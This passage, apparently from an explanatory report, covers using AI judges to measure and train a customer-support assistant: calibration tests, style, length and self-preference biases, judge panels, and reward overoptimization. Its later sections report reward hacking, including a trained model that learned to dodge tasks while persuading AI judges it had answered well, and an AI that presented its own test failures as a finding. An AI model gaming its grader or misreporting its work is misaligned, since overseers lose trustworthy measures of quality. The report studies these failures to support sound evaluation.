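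This guarantee is useful to someone who needs a reliable verdict on each answer, but less useful for estimating a win rate. Suppose the judge is confident on 6,000 of 10,000 pairs, and both the judge and customers prefer the new answer in 60 percent of those. On the other 4,000, customers prefer the new answer only 35 percent of the time. The overall win rate is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 35, or 50 percent, but a team that reports only the confident cases will announce 60 percent. Dorner and colleagues warn of this kind of bias, which arises when the judge's abstentions are related to how well the system did.

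The team therefore has to include the uncertain cases by having people label all of them or a random sample. It should also have people label a few of the confident ones, because even with 90 percent agreement, the win rate on those pairs can be off by up to ten points. With both samples, selective judging becomes a version of Kim's stratified design, in which people label a larger share of the cases that are hard for the judge.

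### Calibrating once and testing each new system

Collecting several hundred labels for every revision is expensive, so a team may want to learn the relationship between judge and people once and reuse it, as Persson and colleagues did with headlines. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, propose a way to check whether that is safe. For the support team it would work as follows:

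1. The judge grades the old prompt's answers, and people grade a random sample of them.
2. The team fits a curve that converts the judge's grade into the expected human grade. The curve may rise or stay level, but never fall. It can also take the length of the answer into account.
3. The judge grades the new prompt's answers, and the team converts these grades with the same curve and averages them.
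4. People grade a small random sample of the new answers, between 50 and 200. The team tests whether the average difference between the human grades and the converted grades is zero.
5. If the new prompt passes, the team uses the converted average. If it fails, the team fits a new curve or declines to report a figure.

The test requires less than Prentice's central criterion. The curve can grade some answers too high and others too low, as long as the errors cancel out for each new prompt. That is enough to estimate an average grade, but not to judge individual answers or particular groups of customers.

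Landesberg and Narayan tried the method on 4,961 questions from Chatbot Arena, answered by five systems. The systems were Llama 3.3 70B, the same model run a second time, the same model with a different prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system instructed to give unhelpful and confusing answers. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model. GPT-5 provided the reference grades, which take the place of human grades in the steps above.

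With reference grades for 5 percent of the answers, the method put 99 percent of the pairs of systems in the right order, at about a fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 grade everything. Averaged over all the sample sizes and labelling rates tested, it ordered 94 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 91 percent for the uncorrected judge. The ranking test was fairly easy. Of the ten pairs, four include the deliberately unhelpful system, and another compares a model with itself.

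The correction made much more difference to the intervals. In 50 repeated runs, the 95 percent intervals calculated from raw judge grades never contained the true value, because the judge's average was wrong and thousands of grades made the intervals around it very narrow. When Landesberg and Narayan calibrated the grades but treated the curve as exact, the intervals contained the true value only 15 to 52 percent of the time. At 1,000 questions with 5 percent labelled, uncertainty about the curve accounted for about 90 percent of the total variance. When they refitted the curve on many random resamples and corrected for its average error, the intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time.

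The test in step 4 passed three of the new systems and flagged the unhelpful one, whose converted grades were too high by an average of 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. An error that large is easy to detect. The unhelpful system still ranked last, so the error would have misled a team about how bad the system was, but not about which system to choose. In a separate experiment on code, where automatic tests supplied the right answers, the method detected a smaller error of 0.065 when GPT-4o mini judged its own work.

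Because GPT-5 supplied the reference grades, the main experiment shows only that a cheap model's grades can predict an expensive model's grades, not people's. Both models come from OpenAI and may share biases that people do not have, in which case GPT-5's grades would match the small judge's mistakes. Human graders are also likely to disagree with one another far more than repeated grades from one model do, so human grades would probably require larger samples. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that a support team would get 99 percent accuracy by having people label 5 percent of its answers.

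Small samples are a particular problem for step 4. With preference labels and a judge like the support team's, an audit of 200 pairs measures the average error to within about six points, and an audit of 50 to within about twelve. A revision that passes could easily have an error larger than its true effect. The team would do better to use the equivalence test described earlier.

It can also use the audit labels to correct the estimate, whether or not the revision passes. The correction adds the average error in the audit to the converted average, which is prediction-powered inference with converted grades in place of raw verdicts. Landesberg and Narayan mention this correction but prefer to withhold the figure after a failed test, because the correction repairs only the average. That is enough for a team that wants only a win rate, but its margin of error then depends mainly on the new labels,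 and the old calibration only slightly reduces how many it needs.

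## Changes that shift the judge without shifting people

Collecting hundreds of human labels for every revision is impractical, so it helps to know which revisions are most likely to mislead a judge. They are the ones that change something the judge weighs differently from people. Common examples are a new style, a new underlying model, a task the judge can't do, and customers whose verdicts nobody has compared with the judge's. Judge errors that affect both prompts' answers equally do little harm, as follows from the formula for unequal errors.

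### Longer answers and heavier formatting

As the earlier example of headings showed, a judge can reward formatting that does nothing for customers.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik tested five judges on pairs of answers that differed in style, length or order. Their style bias ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 on a scale where zero means no preference, and they mostly favoured answers with headings, bullet points and bold type over plain prose. Their position bias, which had been severe in Claude-v1, was at most 0.04, so it had nearly disappeared on average. But order still affected individual verdicts in Han and Kim's study, where swapping the two answers changed the verdict in 11 to 22 percent of comparisons, depending on the judge.

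Length bias is harder to predict, because judges differ even in its direction. Soumik found that Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers (0.24 to 0.44), Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). All five could still recognise missing content, choosing a complete answer over a truncated copy 88 to 100 percent of the time. Replacing the judge may therefore reverse the direction of the length bias.

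Researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University measured how often changing an answer's presentation reverses an AI judge's verdict. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), they looked for features behind 1,830 cases in which judges and people had unanimously disagreed, then rewrote answers to add each feature. Turning an answer into a comprehensive list reversed 28.6 percent of verdicts on average, and 39.4 percent of GPT-4o's. Adding a focus on implementation reversed 19.6 percent, a professional tone 15.4 percent, and technical jargon and a narrative structure about 8 percent each.

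In a separate test, changing an answer's length reversed 36.6 percent of GPT-4o's verdicts. Soumik found the same model almost neutral about length, but the two results are compatible if many reversals go in opposite directions and cancel out. A team therefore can't use a reversal rate to predict how far its win rate will move. Not every reversal is a mistake, since some customers also find a list easier to use.

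The support team can measure how much the judge overstates a change in style by restyling old answers. The team has a model rewrite 400 of the old prompt's answers in the new prompt's style without changing the content, and someone reads a sample to confirm that the information is the same. The judge and the customers then compare each original with its rewrite. If the judge prefers the rewrites 66 percent of the time and customers prefer them 54 percent of the time, the judge will overstate a purely stylistic revision by about 12 points. The margin of error on the customers' figure is about five points.

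### What length adjustment repairs

Many evaluators deal with length by statistical adjustment. They fit a model of the judge's verdicts such as

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta + \varphi d$$

where $P$ is the chance that the judge prefers the new answer and $d$ is the number of extra words in it. They then set $d$ to zero and report the win rate the new prompt would have if both answers were equally long.

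This removes the whole effect of length on the judge, including any part that people share. Suppose the judged win rate is 58 percent and the new answers are typically 60 words longer. In past labelled pairs, 60 extra words added six points to an answer's win rate with the judge and four with customers. The adjustment subtracts all six points and leaves 52 percent. But customers also like longer answers, so the team should subtract only the two-point difference, which leaves 56 percent. Removing the judge's whole preference for length in the SummEval experiment was the same mistake.

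Adjustment also works less well when the new prompt makes nearly every answer longer, because few pairs then have answers of equal length and the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Even a perfect correction for length would not remove the preference for lists and headings. EconoTimes reports that the Microsoft and Yonsei researchers' regression adjustment, which does not require retraining the judge, corrected about 31.8 percent of the shifts in preference caused by bias.

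Other remedies work for some judges and not for others. Soumik compared nine remedies, and the most successful raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points, while the gains for Gemini Pro and GPT-4o were small enough to be due to chance. The best combination of judge and remedy reached 71 percent agreement, and the win rate can still be far off at that level.

### The judge's own answers and those of its relatives

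A judge may also prefer text that it wrote itself (self-preference) or text from other models by the same developer (family preference). These preferences matter when the revision replaces the model, particularly if the replacement comes from the judge's developer. They matter little if the support team runs both prompts on the same model, because the preference then applies to both answers. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarises Google's advice on auditing judges, which includes higher scores for related models among the biases to look for.

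*Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026), published on 30 September, compares AI judges with human voters. In the design Han and Kim describe, twelve models judged 1,460 English comparisons from 2026 that visitors to Arena's site had already voted on, including some in which the judge had written one of the answers. Most of the judges favoured their own answers and those of sibling models. Arena reports that, on average, judges preferred their own answers 70 percent more often than people did, so if people chose a model's answers in 40 of 100 comparisons, the model itself would choose them in 68.

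Han and Kim's data show how easy it is to misread a family preference. They calculated how many points higher or lower each judge put a developer's models than voters did, using comparisons in which only one model came from that developer.

| Judge (developer) | Anthropic models | Google models | OpenAI models | Mistral models | Alibaba models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
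| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Flash-Lite appears to favour Google's models, but Haiku, an Anthropic model, favours them almost as much, and the two judges' preferences are similar for every developer. Voters ranked Google's and OpenAI's models in the top four and Anthropic's in the bottom three. Both judges may therefore be exaggerating real gaps between models, as the judges in Kargi and Salinas's study did, and sharing a developer with a model may have little effect on a judge's preferences.

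Opus and Sonnet ranked the Anthropic models that voters had placed last higher than voters did, which exaggeration can't explain. Both ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while voters ranked it seventh. But Luna, from OpenAI, favoured Anthropic's models far more than Opus and Sonnet did, so something in those models' writing may appeal to several judges regardless of developer. A test of whether a judge favours related models should also check whether unrelated judges favour the same models.

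### Self-preference, better answers and hard questions

A good model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how often this preference is justified, using mathematics, factual and programming questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97 percent of the time when it chose its own answer. But it also chose its own answer in 86 percent of the cases where that answer was wrong.

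A model that is usually right would produce both figures if it always chose its own answer. Most of its choices would be correct, and it would be wrong whenever the other answer was better. Chen and colleagues show that most self-preference in strong models coincides with better answers, but that does not mean the models can tell when their answers are better.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, object that choosing one's own wrong answer is not necessarily self-preference either. A model that got a question wrong probably finds it hard, and may judge any two answers to it badly. They therefore added a control. For each question, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer $o_J$ with a wrong answer $o_K$ from another model, kept the same better answer $o_R$ as the opponent, and asked the judge again. If $s$ is the probability that the judge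 votes for the inferior answer, the effect of authorship is

$$\Delta = s(o_J, o_R) - s(o_K, o_R)$$

They applied this control to four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, the judges' general difficulty with the questions accounted for 89.6 percent of the self-preference that the original methods measured. On two sets of news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose their own inferior summaries nearly half the time, but chose other models' inferior summaries even more often. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* had used the same sets and linked a model's self-preference to its ability to recognise its own text.

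Some models still showed a large bias, but the average includes many whose measured bias fell to zero or below with the control. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, seven of eleven models kept a statistically significant self-preference. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 65 percent of the time, and 23 of those percentage points were due to authorship. For Qwen2.5-72B the figures were 62 percent and 19 points. Most of the judges were models from 2024, and on open-ended tasks other AI models decided which answer was better, so the experiment is stronger evidence about exams than about human preferences.

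Larger models still tended to show more self-preference after the correction. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues also found that greater ability did not reduce self-preference and could increase it. The effect may depend on the task. When models graded stories in Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), they favoured models from their own family only slightly.

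The support team can adapt the control to preference labels:

1. Customers compare answers from the judge's own model with answers from a reference model, and the team keeps the pairs in which they preferred the reference answer.
2. For the same questions, the team finds answers by a third model that customers also liked less than the reference answer.
3. The judge compares both kinds of losing answer with the reference answer.
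4. The team subtracts one rate from the other. If the judge chooses its own model's losing answers 45 percent of the time and the third model's 40 percent of the time, authorship accounts for five points and ordinary error for the other 40.
5. It repeats the comparison with answers that customers preferred, because a judge may also give its own good answers too much credit.

Researchers can also attempt the same separation with statistical models, without matched answers. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, point out that such models must account for real differences in quality and for differences in how judges and people use a rating scale. Roytburg and colleagues reply that the *Play Favorites* method does not distinguish justified from unjustified self-preference.

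If the judge puts its own model's win rate eight points too high, the team gets the wrong answer whether the judge recognised the text or couldn't follow it. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Using an unrelated judge removes a preference due to authorship, but if its ability is similar, it may repeat the mistakes on hard questions.

Disguising the author is less reliable than changing the judge. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2026) reduced self-preference by replacing a few words with synonyms, but self-preference returned when they removed differences in style more thoroughly. Asking the judge to reason at length before its verdict has also had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues, using their control, found that it helped some models and made Qwen models worse.

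### Models trained on the judge's answers

Suppose the support team wants a cheaper assistant. It has a large model write 20,000 example replies, trains a small model on them, and then uses the large model to judge whether the small one is good enough. The small model has learned the judge's phrasing and structure, so the judge may score it higher for them. Li et al. (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, confirmed such a bias across several judges and benchmarks. They consider it widespread and harder to detect than previously known biases.

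A judge's bias toward a model trained on its outputs is hard to detect because the two models can have different names, sizes and developers, and are connected only through the training data. A team that made its own training set can look up which model wrote it. A team that buys a model can ask the supplier, though the supplier may not know or may not tell. A more dependable check is to have customers compare the model with another of similar quality that was trained on other data. If the judge's disagreements with customers mostly favour the first model, and an unrelated judge's don't, the judge is probably favouring a model trained on its outputs.

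### Tasks the judge cannot do itself

A judge that can't tell a correct refund procedure from an invented one has to rely on qualities it can recognise, such as fluency and confidence. A revision that only corrects the procedure will therefore hardly change the judge's ratings. If the revision also makes the replies sound less confident, the judge may rate them as worse even though they have improved.

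Chen and colleagues found that models better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.71 for factual questions, 0.80 for mathematics and 0.90 for code. Part of this correlation is automatic, because one of the two answers was always the judge's own. A judge that always chose its own answer would look more accurate the better it was at the task. A team still has reason to be wary of a judge that fails at the task, but success at the task is weak evidence that a model can grade other people's work.

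Professional work is a harder test than exam questions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a study in which the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

A model can fall short because it fails to detect flaws in its work, as happened in an earlier round of the same project. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra did not allow the models it was testing enough text to finish, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A judge that missed the same flaw would reward a report for that finding, whoever wrote it. If a judge preferred its own report to a better human one, a team could test whether authorship was the cause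 by having the judge compare other models' reports with the human one.

The support team can test its judge's competence with planted errors. It copies 200 replies that an experienced agent has approved, changes one fact in each copy, such as a delivery date or a step in the refund procedure, and has the judge compare each copy with its original. Suppose the judge picks the original 60 percent of the time. If it picks at random whenever it misses an error, it detects only 20 percent of the errors, because 20 + 80/2 = 60.

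The result also implies that the judge would miss most of a real improvement of this kind. Suppose a revised prompt corrects such an error in 10 percent of replies and leaves the others equally good. Experts who always notice the error would give the revised prompt a win rate of 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100, or 55 percent. The judge would give it 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 60, or 51 percent, and so miss four of the five percentage points of improvement.

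Customers may not notice the error either, so the judge could reproduce their verdicts accurately and still miss it. The team should use its agents' verdicts as the true outcome for these changes. It can also give the judge the order record or the refund policy and repeat the test to see whether that helps.

### Languages, customers and subjects missing from the validation data

A judge's record covers only the people and questions in the sample that produced it, and a high overall figure can hide a poor result for a small group. If the judge agrees with English-speaking customers on 84 percent of pairs and with Portuguese-speaking customers on 60 percent, and a tenth of the pairs come from Portuguese speakers, overall agreement is about 82 percent. The judge would look reliable, but the team could not trust it to evaluate a revision meant to improve the Portuguese replies.

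Limited evidence suggests that AI judges can agree with voters about as well in other languages as in English. Han and Kim wrote their judging instruction in English, but 1,471 of their 4,000 comparisons were in other identified languages. Four of the five judges agreed with voters slightly more in those comparisons than in English. Flash-Lite's kappa was 0.33 outside English and 0.29 in English. Its ranking of the nine models matched the voters' ranking somewhat less well outside English, with a Kendall's tau of 0.83 against 0.94, but that is a difference of only about two pairs of models. These figures combine all the other languages, so a judge could still do poorly in any one of them.

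The evidence on customer groups, described earlier, comes from a simulation in which a judge that followed the larger group passed the test for replacing a human rater. The subject being judged also matters, since the models that labelled skin lesions well by colour did badly on shape. In both cases, nobody could have predicted the direction of the error from the overall result. A judge might give a revision too much credit for one group and too little for another.

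The remedy is to label a separate random sample for every group that a revision is likely to affect. A sample of 100 pairs reveals only serious problems. If the judge and the group disagree on 40 of the 100, the estimate of the judge's error in the win rate has a margin of about 12 points either way. If the team can't afford more labels, it should decide on the revision using the group's own verdicts rather than the judge's.

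### Why a panel of judges adds less than it seems to

A team that distrusts one judge may ask nine and take the majority verdict. This would work very well if the judges made their mistakes independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested majority voting with nine models from seven developers. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their majority label counted as the correct answer.

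The average correlation between two judges' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.391. A standard formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

For nine judges, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding judges of the same kind could never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli obtained similar values on two other collections of sentences and on a task of choosing the better of two answers.

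Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0 percent, and its best member alone reached 71.8 percent. On the other two collections, the best single judge beat the panel by 84.2 to 77.7 percent and by 91.2 to 88.7 percent. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped, and the methods Kohli tried closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even with access to the right answers. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them.

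A panel still has some value for a team with no human labels, because the team can't know which judge is best. Kohli notes that earlier work found panels better than the average single judge. Han and Kim's results fit both findings. The majority verdict of their five judges ranked the models much better than Luna did (a tau of 0.78 against 0.17), but not as well as Haiku or Flash-Lite (0.89). A panel therefore offers some protection against relying on a very poor judge. But agreement among judges doesn't prove the conclusion correct, as Han and Kim also showed when they repeated a comparison with a second judge.

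A panel of judges can improve a win rate when its members' biases point in different directions. Combining a judge that favors long answers with one that favors short answers can cancel some of the length bias, and using judges from different developers can dilute each judge's preference for models from its own family. Neither will remove a bias that most judges share, such as a preference for headings. All five of Han and Kim's judges placed the Mistral and Alibaba models lower than voters did, so no combination of the five would have corrected that difference.

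### When the disagreeing voter is in the minority

When several AI judges all disagree with a human vote, they are not necessarily wrong. In Han and Kim's data, all three of the cheaper judges disagreed with the voter in 15.8 percent of the comparisons where each judge picked a winner. If their disagreements were independent, the figure would have been 3.5 percent. But each comparison had only one vote. If that person clicked the wrong button or had unusual taste, every judge that chose the answer most people prefer would disagree with the vote.

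Han and Kim give two reasons to think that this happened often. First, all three judges reached the same wrong conclusion on only one of the 23 pairs of models that people clearly ranked, and the quirks of single voters average out in those rankings. Second, all three judges disagreed with a voter less often when people had a clearer preference between the two models.

The same doubt applies to a striking result from Arena's analysis. Even when all twelve judges chose the same answer, the voter agreed only 60.6 percent of the time. Suppose that in each of these comparisons a share $p$ of people prefers the more popular answer, and that the judges pick that answer with probability $q$. The expected agreement with one voter is

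$$qp + (1-q)(1-p)$$

A single vote per comparison can't show whether $p$ is 0.606 or 0.7. If $p$ is 0.606, the judges could have picked the popular answer every time. If $p$ is 0.7, $q$ would be about 0.77, so the judges must have picked the unpopular answer in nearly a quarter of the comparisons.

To find out why its judges agree with one another but not with the customer, a team can draw a random sample of the pairs where this happens and show each pair to ten more customers. If most of them side with the judges, the original vote was a minority view. If most side with the original customer, the judges share a bias, and the team can look for what the answers they preferred have in common. The team can still estimate a win rate with one vote per pair, because minority votes belong in the share of votes it is trying to measure.

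### Checks for each kind of change

| Change | Expected error in the judged effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers become longer or shorter | Depends on the judge; several favour longer answers and at least one favours shorter | Estimate the effect of length on the judge and on customers, and correct only for the difference |
| More headings, lists or formal language | Usually too high | Restyle old answers without changing their content, and compare the judge's preference with customers' |
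| A switch to the judge's own model or a relative | Often too high, but some judges mark their relatives down | Replace the judge's losing answers with another model's losing answers; see whether unrelated judges favour the same model |
| A switch to a model trained on the judge's answers | Too high | Trace who wrote the training data; compare the judge's disagreements with customers with those of an unrelated judge |
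| Corrections that the judge can't verify | Too close to zero, or in the wrong direction if the style changes too | Plant known errors in good replies; use experts' verdicts as the true outcome |
| A new language, customer group or subject | Unknown | Label a separate random sample from that group or subject |

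## Using the judge's preferences to train a model

So far, the support team has written its own revisions and used the judge to measure them. If it trains the assistant on the judge's verdicts, those verdicts shape how the assistant changes. Training also rewards answers the judge wrongly prefers, so the assistant gives more of them. The agreement between the judge and people that the team measured on ordinary answers then no longer applies to the trained assistant's answers.

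Medicine has only a weak counterpart to training on a judge's preferences. A drug company may screen many compounds and develop the one that raises HDL cholesterol most, which favours compounds whose effect on the marker exceeds their benefit. But the company selects only a few times, and the compounds don't change between selections. A training run selects at each of several hundred steps, and each step starts from answers that earlier steps have shifted. Medicine's record of failed surrogates may therefore understate the risk of training on a judge's preferences.

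### How training on AI preference labels works

Developers call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In a common version, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used, the support team would proceed as follows:

1. The assistant writes eight answers to each of a batch of customers' questions.
2. The judge scores every answer, or compares the answers in pairs and gives each one its share of wins.
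3. The training program subtracts the average score of the eight answers from each score and divides by their standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the model so that answers with a positive result become more likely and answers with a negative result less likely.
5. The adjusted model answers new questions, and the cycle repeats.

If seven answers score 4 and one scores 8, the higher-scoring answer gets +2.6 and the others get −0.4 each. One mistaken 8 therefore pushes the model hard in the wrong direction.

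Some developers first train a reward model on the judge's preference labels, because a reward model takes less compute to run than the judge. Others have the judge check each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria that are each worth points.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which Harrison Lee and colleagues first published in 2023, compared models trained on AI labels with models trained on human labels. On a summarization task, people judged the trained models' own summaries, which is the right kind of evidence, and liked both kinds of model about equally. This shows that AI labels can work as well as human ones, but it doesn't show how long a developer can keep training against them.

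### Scores that rise while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a developer optimizes a language model too much against a reward model. Human labels were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model instead of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimized language models against the smaller reward models, and checked the results with the large one.

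The small reward models' scores kept rising. The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton call this overoptimization. They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n, in which the model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. For best-of-n, the reference score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, and $\beta$ determines how quickly errors reduce the gain. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces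 the second $d$, and the curve again rises and falls.

Larger reward models and more labels gave better results. A penalty for moving away from the original model helped no more than stopping training early would have. The reference score came from a model, so the experiment shows how one reward model's scores diverge from another's. The curve for people could peak earlier or later. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits methods that train directly on preference labels, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid the problem.

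### An example with rare, large errors

A judge that is nearly always right can still mislead, as a small example with invented numbers shows. The assistant writes $n$ answers to each question, and the customer receives the one the judge scores highest.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Customers' rating | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 60% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 39% | 8 | 8 |
| Recites every policy but omits the delivery date | 1% | 2 | 10 |

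If the team tests the judge on random pairs of answers, the judge is wrong only when exactly one of the two is a recital, so it agrees with customers on 98 percent of pairs. But when the judge selects one of $n$ answers, the customer receives a recital if any of them is a recital, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$.

| Answers to choose from | Judge's average score | Customers' average rating | Recitals among the chosen answers |
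|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 1% |
| 4 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 4% |
| 8 | 8.1 | 7.5 | 8% |
| 16 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 15% |
| 64 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 47% |
| 256 | 9.8 | 2.5 | 92% |

Having the judge choose among a few answers helps customers, because it mostly replaces fair answers with good ones. Beyond about six answers, there are hardly any fair ones left to replace, and adding more mostly leads the judge to pick more recitals. With 64 answers, customers are worse off than if the team had not used the judge.

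This happens because the judge's error has a heavier tail than quality. No answer is better than an 8, but the judge sometimes overrates an answer by eight points. Gao, Schulman and Hilton show that selection would keep helping if quality and error were independent and normally distributed. If they also had the same variance, each extra point of judged score would bring half a point of real quality. A team therefore needs to know about the judge's rare, large errors as well as its average error.

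Those errors are hard to find in advance. More than a third of the time, a sample of 100 ordinary answers would contain no recitals. Among 20 answers, each chosen from 64 candidates, about nine would contain one.

### Where judges failed as rewards

Recent experiments have produced the same divergence with newer judges. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of three stronger models. Before training, the judge matched the stronger models on 83 percent of criteria. Of the criteria the judge newly credited as training went on, the share that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. On HealthBench, a separate collection of health questions, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain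 by step 450.

With a stronger judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15 and 21 percent, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended. But according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), AI judges that compared whole answers without seeing the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent of questions. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for mentioning things and left out faults such as irrelevance.

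In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a model on medical rubrics raised its score on the kind of criteria it had trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the fall came within the first 50 of 300 steps. The paper attributes the fall to adding up points, which lets a model make up for missing the key decision by satisfying easy criteria. Grouping the same criteria so that a model earned points only by meeting a whole group recovered about a third of the loss. Incomplete rubrics may also be to blame, since two thirds of the loss remained. An AI model applied both sets of criteria, so the study measures how well the answers met the physicians' written criteria, not what physicians would have thought of the answers.

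Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately planted biases in the judge, so unlike in the other studies, the biases were known beforehand. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as praising itself. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the bonus after 68 to 478 steps, while the score without the bonus stalled or fell. One model trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 23.7 on a test of following instructions, compared with 33.3 for a model trained without it. But the self-praising model did slightly better on Arena-Hard, which is scored by an AI judge (10.5 against 8.5), so a judge-scored benchmark could have hidden the damage.

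In a more serious case, Liu and colleagues trained small judges to imitate a larger model, which also served as the reference. Some judges gave a score immediately, while others learned to imitate the larger model's reasoning and wrote it out before scoring. Models trained with judges that scored immediately earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, but their reference scores fell. With judges that reasoned first, the reference scores rose too, and one small model won about 90 percent of its creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, which used a different judge. When the researchers read 100 of that model's answers, they found that it had learned to avoid the task and persuade AI judges that it had responded well. Neither the reference model nor the Arena-Hard judge, which had played no part in the training, had detected this.

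Agreement on ordinary answers did not predict these results. In Liu and colleagues' tests, agreement with the reference was slightly higher for a judge that scored immediately (an alpha of 0.88) than for the smaller judge that reasoned first (0.86). Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, report that models learned to exploit the more accurate of two judges in all three training runs, but the less accurate one in only one of three. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a standard test but produced better models when used for training.

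### Where training worked

The most direct evidence of success comes from *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen models. The team had its model write four versions of each web page. A program clicked through every version, and a judge scored recordings of these sessions. After the team trained the model on the best version of each page, its score in the team's own human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. The team had also tried judges that looked only at code and screenshots, and found that models raised their scores by writing ever longer code.

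Arena reported another success with human votes in October 2026. It trained an image generator, FLUX.2-dev, on rewards that combined a rubric with preferences learned from 5 million votes, and the model reached second place on Arena's live leaderboard. As with Meta's experimental Llama 4, winning votes doesn't show that the images were more useful.

The "+50 Arena points" gain in Arena's summary of a study published in November is an estimate based on an AI judge's comparisons, not a third result from public votes. In the study, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the researchers trained a reward model on 20,160 human preferences between websites, showing it recordings of a program using each site. They then used the reward model to train a small model to build websites. An internal AI judge, calibrated to Arena's data and leaderboard, compared the trained model's sites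 with the original model's. The win rate rose by 6.72 points, which the researchers converted into a gain of more than 50 points on the leaderboard. No people voted on the trained model's sites, and the comparison left out sites that failed to build or display.

Some of the study's evidence doesn't depend on a judge. The new model wrote 35.7 percent less code than a model trained with a reward model that read only code, and its sites failed to build 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.7 percent for the other model's. The training probably improved the websites, but nobody has measured how much better Arena's visitors find them.

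Exams provide another independent check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) found that training with rubrics in medicine and science also raised scores on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that involves no rubric. Other gains are small. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), two judges kept out of training scored the trained model higher, but one did so by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper treats the training judge's score as uninformative because training is bound to raise it.

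### What the successful cases have in common

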